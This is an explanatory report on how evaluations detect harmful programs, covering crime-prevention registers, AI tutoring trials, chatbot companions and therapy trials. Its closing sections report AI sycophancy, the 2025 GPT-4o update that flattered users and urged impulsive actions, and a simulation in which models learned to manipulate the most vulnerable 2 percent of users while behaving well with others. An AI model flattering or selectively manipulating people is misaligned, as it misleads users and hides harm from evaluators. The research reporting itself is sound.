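Evaluators mostly measure the benefit that the program promised. Welsh and Rocque counted only offending, so a program that made participants depressed without affecting crime would not be among their 22. Crime prevention studies also tend to follow people for only six or twelve months, but the harm to test scores in Tennessee took years to appear. But a program that does badly on one measure may still be worth having. Welsh and Rocque obtained the original reports of 20 of the studies that found harm, and ten of these also had null or positive results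 on other outcomes.

Unwelcome results may also stay unpublished. Fifteen of the 22 harmful studies were dissertations or government reports, including Michigan's 1967 trial of prison visits, so someone who read only journals would have found seven. Welsh and Rocque could count the other 15 only because the reviews they used had searched beyond journals. They don't report how many of the remaining 552 studies were unpublished, so their count doesn't prove that journals are less willing to publish harmful results.

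### How the registers grade programs

Few officials have time to track down dissertations. Clearinghouses do this for them and keep public registers of programs, rated by the evidence for their effects.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's clearinghouse, used to give each program one overall rating. According to The Trace (2021), it rated the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation in New York, "no effects" because the program had not significantly reduced convictions or rearrests. The researchers who had studied the program had concluded that it achieved most of its aims, and they appealed the rating. One of them, the economist Paul Heaton, argued that most people would welcome a program that let many more people out of prison without making the public less safe. CrimeSolutions began to rate each outcome separately in 2025, but the old single ratings remain on the site, according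 to its *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025*.

CrimeSolutions' *Calculating Outcome-Based Program Ratings* sets out the new rules. Reviewers score each study from 0 to 3. A study with sound methods gets at least 1. It gets 2 if the program also had a clear and sound theory, or if the study confirmed that staff delivered the program as planned, and 3 if both are true. Reviewers average the scores, giving randomized trials more weight, and pool the effects. The rating then depends on both:

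| Pooled effect on the outcome | Average score above 2.1 | Average score below 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly good, with no negative effect in any study | Effective | Promising |
| Significantly bad | Negative Effect | Inconclusive Evidence |
| Not significant | Ineffective | Inconclusive Evidence |

These rules require stronger evidence for harm than for benefit. Suppose the only study of a program is a sound randomized trial that did not check how staff delivered the program, so the trial scores 2. If it finds a significant benefit, the program is rated "Promising". If it finds an equally large harm, the evidence is rated "Inconclusive". An unsound program theory lowers the score in the same way, which can help a harmful program avoid the "Negative Effect" rating. As a safeguard, a negative effect in any single study rules out both favourable ratings.

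"Ineffective" is also a misleading label for many null findings. The score does not depend on a study's size, so a small trial can get a 3. The invented mentoring trial of 200 boys had a null finding that leaned towards harm. If it were well documented, the program would be rated "Ineffective", which according to CrimeSolutions' *Rated Programs* means that it "will not achieve the intended outcome". A trial that small can't support such a confident statement, and someone who saw only the label wouldn't know that the program may be harmful.

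The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's register, has a better label for null findings, "uncertain effects", and has categories for negative and potentially negative effects. Tyler and Drew report that the vast majority of its ratings are "uncertain effects".

Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, based at the University of Colorado, certifies programs that have good evidence of benefit and no evidence of harm. Its list therefore omits both harmful programs and untested ones. This makes the list much less useful for deciding whether to stop an existing program than for choosing a new one.

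Some registers report a number or a direction instead of a verdict, which makes harm easier to show. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy, which the state legislature created, estimates each program's gain or loss in dollars. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation's toolkit for schools reports effects in months of progress, and lists the effect of making pupils repeat a year as about minus three months. The College of Policing's toolkit for police forces shows whether a program raises or lowers crime, and grades the quality of the evidence separately.

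### Prison visits in three registers

CrimeSolutions rates prison visits "Ineffective", although the pooled trials show a significant increase in offending. The text accompanying the rating cites two meta-analyses that found higher reoffending among participants, and gives an odds ratio of 1.47 from an older edition of the review by Petrosino and colleagues. Under the register's own definitions, these findings fit "Negative Effects" much better. An official who looked only at the rating would think the visits had no effect, and might see little harm in letting a popular program continue.

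The College of Policing's *Scared Straight programmes* (2015) is clearer, classifying the effect as an overall rise in crime and the evidence as "very strong". That grade reflects how thorough the review was, not how large or recent the underlying trials were. The page also wrongly presents the odds ratio of 1.68 as a 68 percent rise in reoffending, which exaggerates the harm.

The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Juvenile awareness programs (including Scared Straight) for court-involved youth* (2023) puts the cost of a visit at $28 per participant in 2018 prices, or $32 in 2022 prices. It estimates the total loss at $20,037:

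| Source of the loss, per participant | 2022 dollars |
|---|---|
| Crime: costs to victims and others | $10,734 |
| Crime: police, courts and prisons | $4,692 |
| Crime: indirect costs | $2,346 |
| Lower earnings, minus savings on college | $2,217 |
| The visit itself, including the economic cost of taxation | $48 |

The institute pooled five of the trials, leaving out those in New Jersey and Illinois, and found an effect size of 0.228 for crime, where a positive number means more crime. The 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.47, so the result narrowly misses statistical significance. Under CrimeSolutions' rules for programs, the same trials could not earn a "Negative Effect" rating. The institute instead uses the estimate and its uncertainty directly, and calculates a 3 percent chance that the benefits exceed the costs. That is much more useful to someone deciding whether to run the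 visits, because it accounts for both how likely the harm is and how much it would cost.

The dollar figure is much less certain than its five digits suggest. The institute assumes that the effect is as large at age 25 as at 17, although most of the trials followed teenagers for a year or less. If the harm faded after that, the loss would be far smaller. The trials also didn't measure earnings, so the institute inferred them from research linking crime to finishing high school. Still, even a small rise in crime would make the visits a net loss, although they cost little to run.

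### A list of harmful therapies

The best-known list of harmful psychological treatments is in the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld's (2007) journal article *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm*. It names about ten that probably or possibly harm some people. To qualify, a treatment had to have lasting harmful effects that independent researchers had replicated. The list includes psychological debriefing, prison visits, boot camps for young people with conduct problems, and D.A.R.E.

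The evidence of harm is stronger for some of these four than for others. Prison visits belong on the list, and debriefing is at least reasonably suspected of harm, but boot camps and the original D.A.R.E. course had null results on average. The stronger evidence against a D.A.R.E. course came from the University of Akron's trial, published two years after Lilienfeld's article.

Another entry was grief counselling for people who are mourning normally. The case against it drew on a widely repeated claim that counselling had made 38 percent of clients worse. Dale Larson and William Hoyt traced the figure to an unpublished dissertation and reported, in the same year as Lilienfeld's article, that the method used to calculate it was invalid.

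Alexander Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, rechecked the statistics behind the whole list. They examined whether the studies had reported their results correctly and had enough participants, and whether the data favoured harm over no effect. They found the evidence of harm ambiguous for most of the treatments, which is a reason to test them better but not to assume that they are safe. The statistics matter less for a few treatments, such as some attachment therapies that involve physically restraining children, which Lilienfeld included because children had died during them.

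### The 2025 cuts

A public register lasts only as long as its funding. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled nearly $900 million of education research contracts, and Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes 'Sledgehammer' to Education Department Contracts* (2025) reported that they included the What Works Clearinghouse. *Institute of Education Sciences*, a 1 December 2026 audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, counts 108 cancelled contracts at the institute that runs the clearinghouse. The Education Department had not consulted the institute's acting director about the cancellations. By January 2026, 170 of the institute's 192 staff had left.

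In June 2025 the department disclosed that it had restarted or planned to restart some of the cancelled work, including regional research laboratories, according to Youth Today's *Education Department reinstates some research and data activities* (2025). The institute later hired at least nine people, seven of whom it had laid off. GAO concluded that the department had not understood what staff the institute needed, and that the institute still had no strategic plan.

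The What Works Clearinghouse survived, and its *Study Review Protocol* (2025) describes a pilot that uses large language models to help with reviews. By early February 2026 the clearinghouse had completed 271 reviews since October, or about two a day, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026). Its home page was still online in October.

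The clearinghouse may stop reviewing individual programs. In a report on its own future, the Institute of Education Sciences (2026) found that the clearinghouse had been losing users, that its most comprehensive products could take up to three years, and that many people now used AI and search engines instead. The report recommends that it stop reviewing individual studies and programs and concentrate on practice guides, which give teachers recommendations and are its most popular product. This may well help teachers, but a guide to what works, unlike a review of a single program, has no obvious place to record that a program did harm. As an example of a question that an AI system might answer from the data, the report gives a request for all literacy programs "with positive effects", but a school that already uses a program also needs to ask about negative effects.

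There may also be fewer new trials to review. The institute held no competitions for new research grants in the 2026 fiscal year, according to AERA's *IES Resumes Research Grant Competitions for FY 2027* (2026). It resumed them in August, but large trials take years, so the gap will probably affect the evidence for some time.

### Does a listing change what gets funded?

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether ratings change decisions. CrimeSolutions doesn't fund programs, but it tells applicants that choosing one with good evidence can strengthen a request for money. The Bronx Defenders' researchers evidently thought a rating mattered enough to appeal against it. Neither fact shows that a rating has changed a decision. In Education Next's *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the "What Works Clearinghouse"*, a writer who has trained educators for decades claims never to have met one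 who used the register. That is one sceptic's experience, but it fits the institute's own finding that the register is losing users.

The best evidence that officials respond to research comes from a trial in Brazil, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Attending the session made their towns about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But these mayors heard in person about a cheap policy that would bring in money. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial of whether officials give up a program that local people may like after finding a bad rating for it on a website.

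Prison visits suggest that evidence can affect funding without ending a program, since the jail tours in Georgia outlasted their state and federal money.

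## What have trials found about AI tools meant to help people?

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pools 14 experiments on whether generative AI tutors help people learn. It reports an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The paper also reports a new experiment with 210 undergraduates, in which a study session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations and access to AI added about a quarter of that. The extra gain from AI later faded, and some of it may not have been learning, because students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test.

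AI tutors help on average, at least in the short term, but some trials have found no benefit and a few have found harm.

### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known harm appeared in a trial at a large high school in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty maths classes took part. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

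During the practice, the control group had only books and notes, a second group had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a tutoring version of that chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with the solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Both programs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The table's scores for the two chatbot groups are the control group's average scores plus the effects reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

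| | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but scored 5.4 points lower in the exam, a difference of 17 percent, or about 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.35). The tutoring version made almost no difference to exam scores, and its interval (−0.11 to +0.08 standard deviations) makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

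Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better when they had not. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, had not expected the harm.

The chatbot might have misled pupils, since it solved the practice problems correctly only 51 percent of the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did worse on exam problems matching those the chatbot tended to get wrong. They did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. By these estimates, a chatbot that made no mistakes would still have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points, or two thirds of the drop, though that figure is too uncertain to rule out zero. The message pupils sent most often was "What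 is the answer?", and the researchers think the main problem was that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch.

### Is it enough to withhold the answers?

The Turkish results suggest that an AI tutor should make students do the work themselves, but another experiment found evidence against restricting access. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports on 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. One group had only a textbook, another could use an AI tutor after reading alone for a time, and a third could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. To the researchers' surprise, students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait.

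The students' incentives may explain the difference. In Turkey, marks for the practice problems counted towards the pupils' grades, so they had a reason to copy answers. Fischer's students were preparing for a test and had little reason to use the tutor for anything except learning. But the restrictions also differed, since one made students wait for the tutor and the other had the tutor withhold answers.

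Students face the same temptation with homework as in the Turkish practice sessions. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports on a trial in a mathematical proof course, which randomly assigned 75 students to get access to AI help earlier than another 78. While only the first group had access, their homework scores were 2.6 points higher. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they scored an estimated 2.5 points lower, with an interval from −5.6 to +0.7. The midterm difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the Turkish result.

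### Sierra Leone and Tennessee

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Google's own tutor in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Half the classes used the tutor in about half their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they learned. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so the training alone can't explain any difference between their results.

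Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more in maths than the others, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, a large figure because pupils in poorer countries typically progress slowly. The same gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google made the tool and helped run the trial, which is a reason for caution, but the researchers registered their analysis in advance and an outside firm wrote and gave the tests. The AEA RCT Registry records that 1,423 pupils, or 81 percent of those enrolled, took both the first and the last test, and that dropout was unrelated to a pupil's group.

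Pupils who started with higher scores benefited more, with the estimated effect rising by 0.195 for each standard deviation in starting score. A pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below would gain about 0.06. If the pattern is a straight line, the effect reaches zero at about 1.3 standard deviations below average, and roughly the weakest tenth of pupils fall below that point. The trial doesn't show that these pupils were harmed, but it gives little reason to think they gained.

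The Tennessee trial was much longer and found much less. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools over two school years. They randomly assigned some grades in each school to spend their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which included other maths software in 14 of the schools.

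The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Some pupils left the remedial sessions because they had improved, and the estimated effect of taking part for a full year is 0.14 standard deviations. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, calls the higher figure "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Both figures are legitimate, but a school deciding whether to adopt the program should probably expect an effect closer to the lower one, because its pupils will also join and leave the sessions during the year.

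The AI tutor probably had little to do with the gain. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI implies about the same benefit per hour of practice, though that comparison is weaker evidence than the trial itself because the pupils who practised without AI were not chosen at random. Pupils in the trial also made little use of the tutor. Almost all of them tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in just 17 percent of sessions that included a wrong answer. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils wrote to it no more than before.

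### Lower grades in Maryland

The University of Maryland's provost wanted a test of its AI assistant before the university offered it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports on the trial, which covered 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their course websites, where it could draw on their teaching materials.

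Among classes taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the AI assistant. Recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes and discussion posts, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual level. The abstract of another version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, reports only the 0.37 figure for grades. The estimated loss was more than twice as large among first-generation college students.

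Few students used the assistant, so it is doubtful that it caused such a serious harm. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those did so only once. If the assistant affected only its users, their average loss would be 0.37 divided by 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations. That would drop a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent, which is not believable.

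The assistant might have affected the other students indirectly. Instructors who had it may have taught differently, and students may have taken it as permission to use other AI programs. A second trial by Sungu and colleagues suggests that AI can affect pupils through their teachers. In that trial, some of 193 teachers at a Turkish school chain received AI assistants. According to FutureEd, the pupils of teachers who received them became less motivated, and those with weaker teachers got lower exam scores.

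A simpler explanation for the Maryland result is that the 15 instructors with the assistant happened to grade more strictly or relied less on the course website. With so few instructors, chance could easily produce such a difference. The trial is weak evidence that the assistant did harm, but it showed no benefit either.

### What separates these results?

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
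|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Use of the AI | About 15 hours per class | A third of practice days for the median pupil | About 15% of students ever opened it |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Tests by an outside firm | The district's standard test | Final course grades |
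| Effect size | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

How much students used the tools partly explains these results. In Sierra Leone the teacher made Gemini part of the lesson, while in the other two trials students had to decide to ask for help, and most didn't. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading tutor in which nearly half of the children left to use it alone never did, even though they had time set aside for it. Adding a human helper raised use by only one to four minutes a week, and Oreopoulos and Low report that the children's achievement did not improve.

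But the Turkish pupils used their chatbot heavily and learned less, so what students ask for also matters. In Sierra Leone, only 5 percent of conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2 percent of its messages. In Maryland, 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for comments on the student's own work. At the end of the term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students instead of answering them.

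The control groups also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a tutor could improve on ordinary lessons more easily there than in Tennessee, where the other pupils were already in small groups and often had good software. Some AI tutors have done well in comparison with better teaching, at least over a short period. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Harvard students learned physics from a specially built tutor or in a well-designed class, and tests given immediately afterwards showed that they learned roughly twice as much from the tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on practice for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

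None of the three trials isolates the effect of the AI from that of the rest of the program. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing pupils who had AI help with pupils who used the same practice software without it, among more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. Those with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from pupils who had AI help and also had to master one kind of problem before moving on, but even those gains were only borderline significant.

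Maryland's poor result also doesn't hold for universities in general. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59, when instructors designed their own ways of using AI. Most of the exams were on paper and supervised. The researchers also compared each class with earlier results, which helps account for some instructors marking harder than others. This is better evidence than Maryland's grades, but it comes from instructors who had planned what the AI was for. Many universities will simply make an assistant available.

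### Companions and loneliness

Trials of AI companions have no exam scores to compare, so they rely mostly on asking people how they feel. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

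By the end of the trial, participants were very slightly less lonely on average and spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results don't show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The differences between the assigned groups were small. The figures below appear to be points on the questionnaires' scales.

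| | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with typing | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice, compared with typing | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |

Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so a difference of 0.04 is an effect size of about 0.05. Even these small differences don't come from a quite fair comparison, because the researchers adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, and the voices made people use it for longer. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes typing. Comparing people who used the chatbot for six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen typists with typical users of the expressive voice, which brings back the kind of difference that random assignment was supposed to remove.

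The most alarming result is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot and more compulsive in using it. This is a correlation, and Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start but not for what happened to them afterwards. Someone who loses a job or a partner in the second week may well become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more, whatever the chatbot does.

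Barshay describes the opposite pattern with an AI maths tutor called Goblins, which a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week went on to score 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, but they may have been more motivated. It would be inconsistent to dismiss this correlation but accept the one about loneliness because it confirms a worry.

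Shorter experiments with a proper comparison have found that AI companions relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of use. This is good evidence about how people feel after a conversation, but little evidence about whether they would have more or fewer friends after a year. The participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were also not typical of heavy users of companions, since 71.5 percent had never used a companion chatbot before.

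### A chatbot as therapist

Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, then gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group over the four weeks. By week eight they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Effect sizes were between 0.8 and 0.9 for depression and nearly as large for anxiety.

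That is a large benefit, and the trial is much better evidence than testimonials. At four weeks, people on the waiting list had improved more than 40 percent as much as Therabot's users, so looking only at the users would have overstated its effect. The difference between the groups may still overstate the benefit, because comparisons with a waiting list can do so and the participants rated their own symptoms. Comparing Therabot with a human therapist or a self-help book would be more useful to someone choosing between them.

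Researchers also monitored the conversations for signs of danger and stepped in when necessary. The result therefore applies to a supervised, purpose-built chatbot, and doesn't show whether it is safe to confide in a general chatbot without supervision.

### Predicting who needs help

Other AI systems predict who is likely to get into difficulty, so that people can offer help early. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gives schools a risk score for each pupil in the middle grades. Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated it with nearly ten years of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The predictions were accurate in that pupils with high risk scores were much more likely to drop out. To see whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs for a warning. The system may have raised graduation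 rates by a few percent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

Accurate predictions can fail to help because the people at highest risk do not always benefit most from help. Suppose that without counselling, 60 of 100 high-risk pupils and 30 of 100 medium-risk pupils will drop out, and that a counsellor can prevent two dropouts in the high-risk group or ten in the medium-risk group. A school that sent the counsellor to the pupils at highest risk would choose the wrong group, even if it predicted risk perfectly. If the counselling is harmful, better predictions will only mean that more of the pupils it harms are high-risk ones. Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin could choose whom to help just as efficiently by looking at schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils.

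Warnings may work better when schools have a plan for responding to them. Ann-Marie Faria and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 73 American high schools either to adopt an early warning system, with a team to act on it, or to carry on as usual. After a year, 10 percent of pupils in schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14 percent in the other schools, and 21 percent had failed a course, compared with 26 percent. The system had no clear effect on suspensions. It used simple warning signs such as absences and failed courses, so the benefit did not depend on sophisticated prediction.

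The most favourable result comes from child protection. *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, 2022) reports a trial covering 4,681 children in which some teams of workers could see a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a family. Children whose cases those teams handled had about 30 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. Hospital records are a much better measure than the workers' opinion of the tool. But serious injuries are rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain and the trial needs to be repeated.

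### Short trials of models that keep changing

Most of the trials of tutors and chatbots ended within weeks. The Turkish pupils took their exam in the same session as the practice, so they may have caught up by the following week, or fallen further behind as later topics built on earlier ones. In Sierra Leone, the last test came as the program ended. The Tennessee trial lasted two years, but its main estimates compare progress within each term. None of these designs would show whether a gain later reversed, as the gains from Tennessee's preschools did.

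Self-reports are a particular problem in trials of AI companions and counselling tools. Participants know whether they have been given a chatbot, and someone who has enjoyed using it for a month may describe that month more favourably. The Turkish pupils with the tutoring version also believed they had done better, but the exam showed that they had not. There is no exam for loneliness, but researchers could at least count how often people see their friends, or look at medical records.

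The trials are also far too small to detect rare but serious harms. If none of Therabot's 106 users had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 3 percent. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a chatbot doubled the risk of a suicide attempt from one to two in a thousand.

By the time researchers publish, the model they tested has usually been replaced. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023, and Google switched to a new version of Gemini six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. The Turkish result may still apply to newer models, even though they make far fewer mistakes in school maths. Bastani's team estimated that wrong answers accounted for only about a third of the harm, and students may rely even more on a chatbot that is always right. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*,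 a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of older and newer versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning.

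## Which of these lessons carry over to AI systems?

Participants' approval was a poor guide to whether the Cambridge-Somerville counselling or the Illinois prison visits helped. AI developers may rely on approval even more than the people who ran those programs did, because they use it to build the product as well as to judge it.

### Training on approval

An AI assistant starts as a model trained to predict text, which developers then adjust to make its answers more useful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which a second model, called a preference model, learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Newer methods also use written principles and AI-generated examples, but human ratings remain central.

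This kind of training can turn a slight preference into a habit. The difference between two answers' scores is usually the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer the first. If people choose a flattering answer over an equally accurate plain one 55 percent of the time, the flattering answer scores higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. That difference is small, but the flattering answer scores higher every time, so training will keep pushing the model towards flattery unless another part of the reward counts against it.

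Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the added reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

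Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it because of the users' response, a decision it later described as wrong. Unlike Cabot's counsellors, OpenAI could see a comparison group, but it used the comparison to find out which version people liked.

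### Does flattery do harm?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where most people would have thought them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Flattery reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined quarrels and by 10 percent in the real ones. Yet participants trusted the flattering replies more and rated them as better.

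The third experiment is the most relevant, though its effect was modest. People who talked to the flattering chatbot were 0.49 points less willing to make amends on a seven-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.75) than those who talked to the other chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that the flattering chatbot scored 0.46 points higher for quality, so anyone choosing between the two by ratings would have picked the more harmful one. But the experiment measured only intentions, and nobody checked who later apologised. It also compared two chatbots with each other, so it can't show whether people would have been more willing to make amends without talking to a chatbot.

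Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who used a chatbot with people who did not. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest or share money, and asked which way each person was leaning. The chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A more flattering version weakened the benefit but did not clearly reverse it, and people found it less useful.

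These results are compatible, because a flattering assistant may be worse than a frank one but still better than none, at least where it also supplies useful facts. An investment decision also differs from a quarrel, in which the chatbot gets only one side's account.

The longest of these experiments also suggests a small harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users spent no less time with other people. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs to be replicated. When another 500 people tried a flattering,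 a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one.

Removing flattery can lower users' approval of an assistant. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant told to put accuracy first gave correct answers 82 percent of the time when challenged, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version. Users found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying, and the emails they wrote with its feedback were neither better nor worse. The lesson about approval therefore carries over well, although the harms from flattery measured so far are small.

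### After the conversation ends

A counsellor at least saw the same boy again two weeks later, whereas an AI developer usually has a record of the conversation but not of what the person did next. Some assistants can now remember earlier conversations, so a user may come back and report how the advice turned out. But the users who come back are unrepresentative, as were the people who came back to the counsellors.

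Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that the user's neighbours were spying on them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Anthropic found that the risky ones got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have adopted Claude's judgments or acted on its advice, for instance by sending a message it had written. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably, much as many of the Cambridge-Somerville men remained grateful for their counselling.

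People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and an AI model sorted the conversations. The researchers could also see only single conversations, so they measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Anthropic suggests that future work include interviews and randomized trials.

### One user in fifty

An average can hide harm to a few people, and training can make this worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because this was a simulation, it doesn't show how often such manipulation happens in real products, but it does show that good average behaviour doesn't rule it out.

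Anthropic found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in roughly one conversation in 300. Suppose an update raises the share of dangerous replies in those conversations from 10 to 15 percent. In a test with 100,000 conversations in each group, the update would produce about 17 extra dangerous replies, too few to affect any overall score. An analyst who looked only at the vulnerable users would have about a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 200,000 conversations in each group, the chance would rise to about 80 percent.

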